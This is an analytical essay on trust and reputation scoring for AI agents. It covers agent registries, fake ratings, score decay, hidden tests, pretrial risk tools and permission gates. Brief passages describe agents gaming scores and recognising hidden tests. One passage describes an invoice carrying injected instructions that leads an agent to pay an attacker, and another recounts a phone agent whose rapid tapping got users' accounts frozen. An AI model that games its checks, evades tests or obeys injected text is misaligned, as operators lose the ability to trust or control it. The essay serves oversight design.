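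Stake weighting also doesn't stop an owner who behaves well on real payments until a large enough one comes along. Suppose an owner earns $50 a week from honest payments and expects to continue for 100 weeks. Her agent's good name is worth at most $5,000 to her. Keeping a $2,000 payment that belongs to someone else would cost her more than it brings, but keeping a $20,000 payment would not. A limit on the size of each payment therefore protects the other side better than a higher threshold does. (This matters mostly between organisations. A company whose own staff run its agents has less reason to fear theft than carelessness.)

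### Starting again under a new identity

A bad record deters an agent from misconduct only if the agent can't get rid of it. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) notes that an agent with a low reputation may gain by changing its identity and starting over.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that honest newcomers lose out when identities are easy to replace. If strangers trusted every newcomer fully, anyone could cheat, discard the name and be trusted again the next day. Cheating is unprofitable only if starting again under a new name loses the cheater at least as much as one act of cheating brings in. If that is $50, every newcomer, honest or not, must lose at least $50 through poor treatment before others trust them. If 1,000 honest newcomers joined each month, they would lose at least $50,000 between them.

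Friedman and Resnick analyse a game in which many players meet at random, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that no stable pattern of behaviour produces significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues", which leaves little room for a better rule that spares the honest ones. Resnick and other colleagues later measured such dues on eBay. An established dealer sold matched batches of old postcards under his own name and under new ones, and buyers were willing to pay about 8 per cent more under his own name.

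By default, Microsoft's toolkit revokes an agent's credentials when its score falls below 300. An agent at 320 would gain 180 points by returning as a new agent, because new agents start at 500. Starting them at 300 would remove that gain but add little work. With top signals on all five dimensions, an agent needs 9 good events to get from 300 to 700, compared with 5 from 500, and the four extra events can be file reads, which take almost no effort.

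The toolkit does better with agents that create other agents. A parent can set a ceiling on its child's score, and the child can't get around it by creating more agents. Every agent also needs a human sponsor, and the registry can list all the agents with the same sponsor. But the specification recommends, and doesn't require, verifying the sponsor before an agent rises above the standard tier, and it doesn't carry a sponsor's bad record over to a new agent.

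Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which lets others trust newcomers at once but keeps out people who expect to earn little. Another of their ideas is to give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace, although somebody then has to make sure nobody gets two. Identity checks for agents don't usually go that far. For financial transactions, Hood's draft requires a verified identity, which an owner can get by proving control of an internet domain or having the agent's founding record entered in a public log. This makes an agent harder to impersonate, but one owner can still register several agents.

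### Ratings in open agent registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it, both at almost no cost. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities were on blockchain markets by October 2026.

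*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every rating on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. It traced which account first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers with a common source as possibly coordinated.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
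| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's average above 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a task. One top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90.

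Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated people may get their first coins from the same place. But in the largest groups, reviewers went through many agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Their aim is less clear, because among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

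Little money was at stake. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, though that was 259 times the cost of changing its score. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money because of a manipulated rating. The standard warns against averaging every rating and leaves filtering to other services, which had barely emerged. These results give more reason to doubt scores that rely on strangers' opinions than to doubt Microsoft's, which come from an operator's own logs.

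Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, capping the influence of reviewers funded by the same source, and requiring proof of a payment or task. They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit and lose it if their rating proves false. Proof of payment shows only that money moved, so it doesn't rule out a buyer and seller with the same owner. Deposits require someone to settle disputes and may discourage honest reviewers, who gain nothing from a rating.

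### Limits on losses

AgentValve limits how much anyone can lose to fake identities, so it doesn't need to detect them. Participants extend trust to each other in amounts of money, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller. The payment ties up an equal amount of trust until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees that trust, while a bad one uses it up permanently.

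Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a dishonest one. The dishonest agent's owner can create any number of other identities that vouch for each other for $1,000, but the honest agents together can't have more than $20 at risk with them at any time. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within this kind of limit.

New sellers, including honest ones, must pay a fee for their first trust. The design also depends on a group of honest participants to start the network, and it limits the size of a loss but doesn't make one less likely. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $100 payment but not for the tiny payments that most registered agents receive.

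### Decay and hidden tests

Because scores decay, an owner has to keep earning trust and cannot rely on an old record. But in Microsoft's toolkit any positive signal resets the decay timer, so an agent that reads a file every hour loses almost nothing, while an agent that makes one careful payment a month loses a great deal. A violation's effect on the running average also falls to less than a tenth of its original size after 22 more events on the same dimension.

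Microsoft's alert for sudden changes in behaviour could catch an agent that switches from reading files to moving money. But an honest agent that has just received permission to make payments makes the same switch, so someone has to investigate each alert.

Hidden tests are a more direct answer, because an owner who doesn't know which requests are tests has to make the agent behave well on all of them. Microsoft's toolkit has a "shadow mode" that returns simulated results instead of carrying out an agent's requests, and an operator could adapt it to run hidden tests. In the tutorial's example, the result of a simulated file write includes a note that it is a simulation, so the operator would have to remove such notes. Even then, an agent may recognise a test from other clues.

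For an owner who misbehaves on purpose, the penalty matters as much as the test. Suppose a share q of requests are tests, misconduct on a real request brings in g, and getting caught costs P. Misconduct doesn't pay if

q × P > (1 − q) × g

If misconduct gains $50 and 1 per cent of requests are tests, the penalty must exceed $4,950 to deter it. If 10 per cent are tests, the penalty must exceed $450. But if the owner can abandon the agent and establish a new one for $50, damage to the agent's reputation can cost the owner at most $50, so more than half of all requests would have to be tests.

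## Alternatives to a single score

When reading files and making payments count towards the same score, an agent can earn the right to make payments by reading files. An operator can avoid this by scoring each class of action separately, correcting a general score with evidence from each class, setting requirements that no score can override, or relying on credentials for particular tasks. An operator can also combine these designs.

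### Separate scores: the Public Safety Assessment

Many US judges see a risk assessment when they decide how to release someone who is awaiting trial. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, notes that many of these tools combine the risks of missing court and being arrested into one score. The Public Safety Assessment instead predicts three outcomes separately: missing a hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

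APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool's official description, lists nine facts about the person's age, current charge and record. Four count towards the score for missed hearings, seven towards the score for new arrests and five towards the score for violence. The first two scores run from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The violence score becomes a "violence flag", which is either present or absent.

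The same fact can have a different weight for each outcome, as the point tables in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) show. A pending charge adds 1 of a possible 7 points to the score for missing court, but 3 of a possible 13 to the score for a new arrest. Being 22 or younger adds 2 points for a new arrest and none for missing court. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and no record therefore scores 1 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest. A 40-year-old with one misdemeanour conviction and two recently missed hearings scores 5 and 3. The older person is the greater risk for missing court and the younger one for a new arrest, so no single score could rank them correctly for both outcomes.

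Different risks also call for different remedies. Gouldin (2016), in *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness*, argues that judges use different release conditions to manage flight risk and danger, and that combining the two may lead them to overestimate both. A text message reminder might get a forgetful defendant to court, but it won't prevent violence. Similarly, an operator might limit an agent's spending if it scores poorly on payments, and check the recipients of its messages if it scores poorly on email.

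Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, checked the assessment against 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico in which the defendant was released before trial.

| Outcome | Rate at the lowest score | Rate at the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing | 11% | 45% |
| New arrest | 8% | 30% |
| New violent arrest | 4.0% (no flag) | 8.7% (flag) |

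The scores carry information, but 91 per cent of the people with a violence flag were not arrested for violence. Among Black defendants, the flag's area under the curve was 0.53, which was not distinguishable from guessing (0.5) in the study.

### How local tables recombine the scores

Each jurisdiction uses its own table to turn the PSA's scores into recommended release conditions. Bernalillo County's table combines the scores for missed hearings and new arrests into six levels of supervision. People who scored 2 for missed hearings and 4 for new arrests were at the same level as people who scored 5 and 4, although 19 per cent of the first group missed a hearing, compared with 37 per cent of the second. Anyone who saw only the level could not tell who most needed help getting to court.

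However, the combined level predicted two of the three outcomes slightly better than the separate scores did. The table shows the area under the curve for each.

| Outcome | Combined level | Separate score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| New arrest | 0.643 | 0.636 |
| New violent arrest | 0.587 | 0.623 (0.571 for the flag) |

All the differences are small. The first two probably arise because missed hearings and new arrests share causes, so evidence about one helps predict the other. Violence depends partly on facts the combined level leaves out, such as whether the current charge is violent. The flag did worse than the full violence score because it reduces that score to a yes or no. Severson and Ferguson suggest that the county consider showing judges the full score instead.

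Whoever writes a table like this also decides how much harm is acceptable. Upturn's *Danger Ahead* argues that such frameworks contain moral judgements that the public does not scrutinise. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of a trial in Wisconsin, found that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a jurisdiction considers missed hearings and new crimes serious enough.

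Courts have to combine the risks at some point, because a judge makes one release decision that could lead to any of the three outcomes. But an operator deciding on a payment can ignore the agent's email score, much as US regulators act on a truck company's result in a single safety category.

The main weakness of separate scores is that each one needs its own data. The PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases. A company may have thousands of records of an agent reading files but only ten of it making payments, so its payment score would be little more than a guess.

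### A general score corrected by each action class

The operator can use the agent's overall conduct as a starting estimate and correct it as payment records arrive. Suppose overall conduct suggests that 1 per cent of the agent's payments will go wrong, and the operator gives this prediction the weight of 100 actions. In effect, the agent starts with an imaginary record of 100 payments and 1 failure. It then makes 10 real payments, and 1 fails. The new estimate is

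(100 × 0.01 + 1) ÷ (100 + 10) = 2 ÷ 110, or about 1.8%

This lies between the 1 per cent that overall conduct suggested and the 10 per cent in the payment record. If m is the starting estimate, w its weight, k the number of failures and n the number of real payments, the general formula is

estimate = (w × m + k) ÷ (w + n)

If the operator accepts a 1 per cent risk, the agent has to make 90 more payments without a failure before its estimated risk falls to that level.

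Each action class has its own estimate, so an agent can qualify for email without qualifying for payments, or the reverse. A new agent also gets a usable estimate on its first day, which separate scores can't provide.

The result depends heavily on the starting weight, which should reflect how much agents with the same general score differ in their payments. If their true failure rates have a standard deviation of s, a standard statistical model (the beta distribution) gives

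w = m × (1 − m) ÷ s² − 1

| Standard deviation of payment failure rates among agents with the same general score | Starting weight | Estimate after 1 failure in 10 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percentage points | 1,099 | 1.1% |
| 1 percentage point | 98 | 1.8% |
| 3 percentage points | 10 | 5.5% |

The more strongly payments correlate with other behaviours, the less these agents differ and the larger the weight should be. Suppose failure rates across all agents have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. In Petrova and Burden's tests, an overall score would correlate with one new test at about 0.73. If the same were true of payments, the starting weight would be 52, and one failure in ten payments would give an estimate of 2.5 per cent instead of 1.8. With the 0.29 correlation from OpenAI's evaluations, the weight would be 26 and the estimate 3.5 per cent. Both correlations compare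 models rather than individual agents, so an operator should replace them with figures from its own payment records as soon as it can.

If an agent's general score is uncorrelated with its failure rate for payments, the operator should ignore the score and start from the average failure rate for payments across all agents.

A weight that is too large can hide a bad agent for a long time. If the operator starts with a weight of 1,000, an agent that fails 10 of its first 100 payments will still have an estimated failure rate of 1.8 per cent. The operator should also keep early payments small, because an agent's estimate for its first payment comes entirely from other actions.

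### Requirements that no score can override

A gate can check facts about each request, whatever the agent's score, and refuse the request if any condition fails. For example, a company might require a person to approve every payment above $1,000, or allow payments only to suppliers already on a list. These requirements restrict even an agent with a perfect record, whereas a cap lowers an agent's total after a bad result.

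Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on trust and authorisation for agents, propose a formula that can have the same effect. They rate each action on how confidential its data are, how hard it is to undo and how widely its effects could spread. The highest rating becomes the action's risk:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Suppose a payment has ratings of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. Its risk is 0.9, the highest of the three, whereas the average would be 0.4. The payment involves little confidential data, but that doesn't offset the risk of a payment nobody can reverse.

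The gate then divides trust by risk. Trust is the product of several ratings between 0 and 1, including how reliable the agent's information is and how safe the tool is. If the result is above an upper threshold, the action goes ahead. If it is between the upper and lower thresholds, a person decides, and if it is below the lower one, the gate blocks the action. Since trust can't exceed 1, an upper threshold of 1.2 means that no action with a risk above 0.83 can go ahead automatically.

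Shi and colleagues apply the formula to a reported incident with the Doubao AI Phone in December 2025. Users had asked the phone's agent to grab tickets in flash sales. It tapped the screen far faster than a person could, and services such as WeChat and Alipay froze the users' accounts. The phone's ordinary permissions did not prevent this, because the users had given the agent control of the screen. Shi and colleagues rate the user's instruction at 1.0, the tool at 0.9, the tapping pattern at 0.2 and the action's risk at 0.9:

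(1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) ÷ 0.9 = 0.2

The result is far below the safety threshold of 1.2, so the gate would have blocked the taps. But the ratings were chosen after the event, so this is an illustration rather than a test. Even with perfect trust, the result would be only 1.11, so the agent could not have bought a ticket on its own at any speed.

The formula is so strict because the risk rating deliberately ignores how likely harm is. Shi and colleagues give sending an email the maximum rating for irreversibility, the same as deleting logs. A thank-you note would therefore need a person's approval every time, and people who approve hundreds of harmless notes may stop reading them closely. Taking the maximum also ignores harms that add up, since an action that is both irreversible and highly confidential gets the same risk rating as one that is only irreversible. Because trust is calculated by multiplying,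 a reliable source can still offset a doubtful tool.

The survey also contains a better argument for requirements than its formula. Shi and colleagues prove that no checker can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. They imagine an agent that runs some program and deletes the system's files only if that program finishes. To judge every such agent, a checker would have to know whether any given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing showed is impossible in general. A gate that refuses all such deletions can stop this agent without predicting what it will do, but it can't prevent harm from actions that nobody thought to forbid or from a series of individually harmless actions.

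### Credentials for particular tasks

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes an agent's reputation as a portfolio of signed credentials instead of a single score. Another agent or an organisation issues each credential for a particular skill. A law firm's software could search for agents whose credential for translating legal documents comes from an issuer the firm trusts, and ignore how well they do everything else.

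An agent's permissions then depend on the stakes. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permission based on facts such as a current safety certificate or a general reputation score above a threshold, so their proposal still uses a general score. For high-stakes tasks, the agent would get access only to what the task requires and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. If it handed part of the work to another agent, it could pass on only the access that part needs, such as permission to read, but not change, certain rows of a supplier list. A sudden drop in the agent's reputation would cancel its access and that of the agents it had delegated to.

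These limits matter because an agent with a valid credential can still be tricked, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. For example, an agent with a valid payment credential might read an invoice with hidden instructions and send money to an attacker. Limiting its access to ten minutes doesn't help if it reads the invoice in that time, but limits on who it can pay and how much still help.

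File reads don't count toward a payment credential, but an agent could still earn one by paying easy invoices, a kind of gaming that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. Like the PSA's violence flag, a credential that only certifies competence also reduces a detailed record to a yes or no. It would be more useful if it listed the number and size of the payments, the number of failures and the version of the model that made the payments. The receiving company could then use those figures in the correction formula above and give them less weight if it didn't trust the issuer.

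The proposal is an untested framework. Credentials would also add work, because somebody has to test agents for each skill and repeat the tests when a model changes. Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, routine tasks should skip the full process, because negotiation and checking could take more effort than the task is worth.

### Formulas and human judgement

An operator who abandons the single score might instead give a human reviewer the agent's full profile and let them decide. The best argument against this comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reached the same conclusion in 1996 from 136 studies. *Clinical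 versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average and did substantially better than human experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even formulas with equal or roughly chosen weights beat expert intuition at predicting outcomes such as students' grades. This finding is a serious defence of agent scores like Microsoft's, whose designers set the weights by hand.

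Formulas do well partly because they treat similar cases alike. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, describes a 2018 study of bail decisions in which judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than they did, presumably because it applied their reasoning more consistently.

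People also use less of a profile than they think. In a bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a two-factor rule best explained the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If a busy reviewer always looks at the same two of an agent's ten dimensions, and any dimension is equally likely to be the bad one, they will miss it 80 per cent of the time, whereas a bad result on any dimension would lower an average at least a little. A profile may therefore lead to worse decisions than a crude score, even though it contains more information.

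Formulas don't always make better decisions than people, however. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula combined the PSA's three scores with some local information to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw this recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and following it automatically would have led to more errors about missed hearings and violent crime than the judge made.

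The trial gives reason for caution about merged recommendations, but it doesn't show that the three scores were at fault. In cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail 36.5 per cent of the time and the judge imposed it 25.2 per cent of the time. The county may have set its cut-offs too low.

Some people also know things that a formula leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using details such as aggravating circumstances well. Judges who did worse gave weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI agent can add new evidence by phoning a supplier to confirm an invoice, but probably not by only rereading the agent's profile.

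The studies by Meehl, Dawes and Grove compare a formula with a person, usually at predicting one outcome. They don't compare one formula for many outcomes with a separate formula for each. They are therefore good evidence for letting software combine an agent's measurements before the agent makes a payment, but not for using the same result to decide about email. The PSA relies entirely on formulas, and it has a separate one for each of the three outcomes it predicts.

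Dawes's result makes separate formulas more practical, because an operator without enough data to fit exact weights can start with equal ones. A payment score could average invoice accuracy and resistance to injected instructions, and an email score could average recipient accuracy and care with confidential information. The operator would still need evidence that each measurement helps predict the relevant harm and of whether a higher value means more or less risk.
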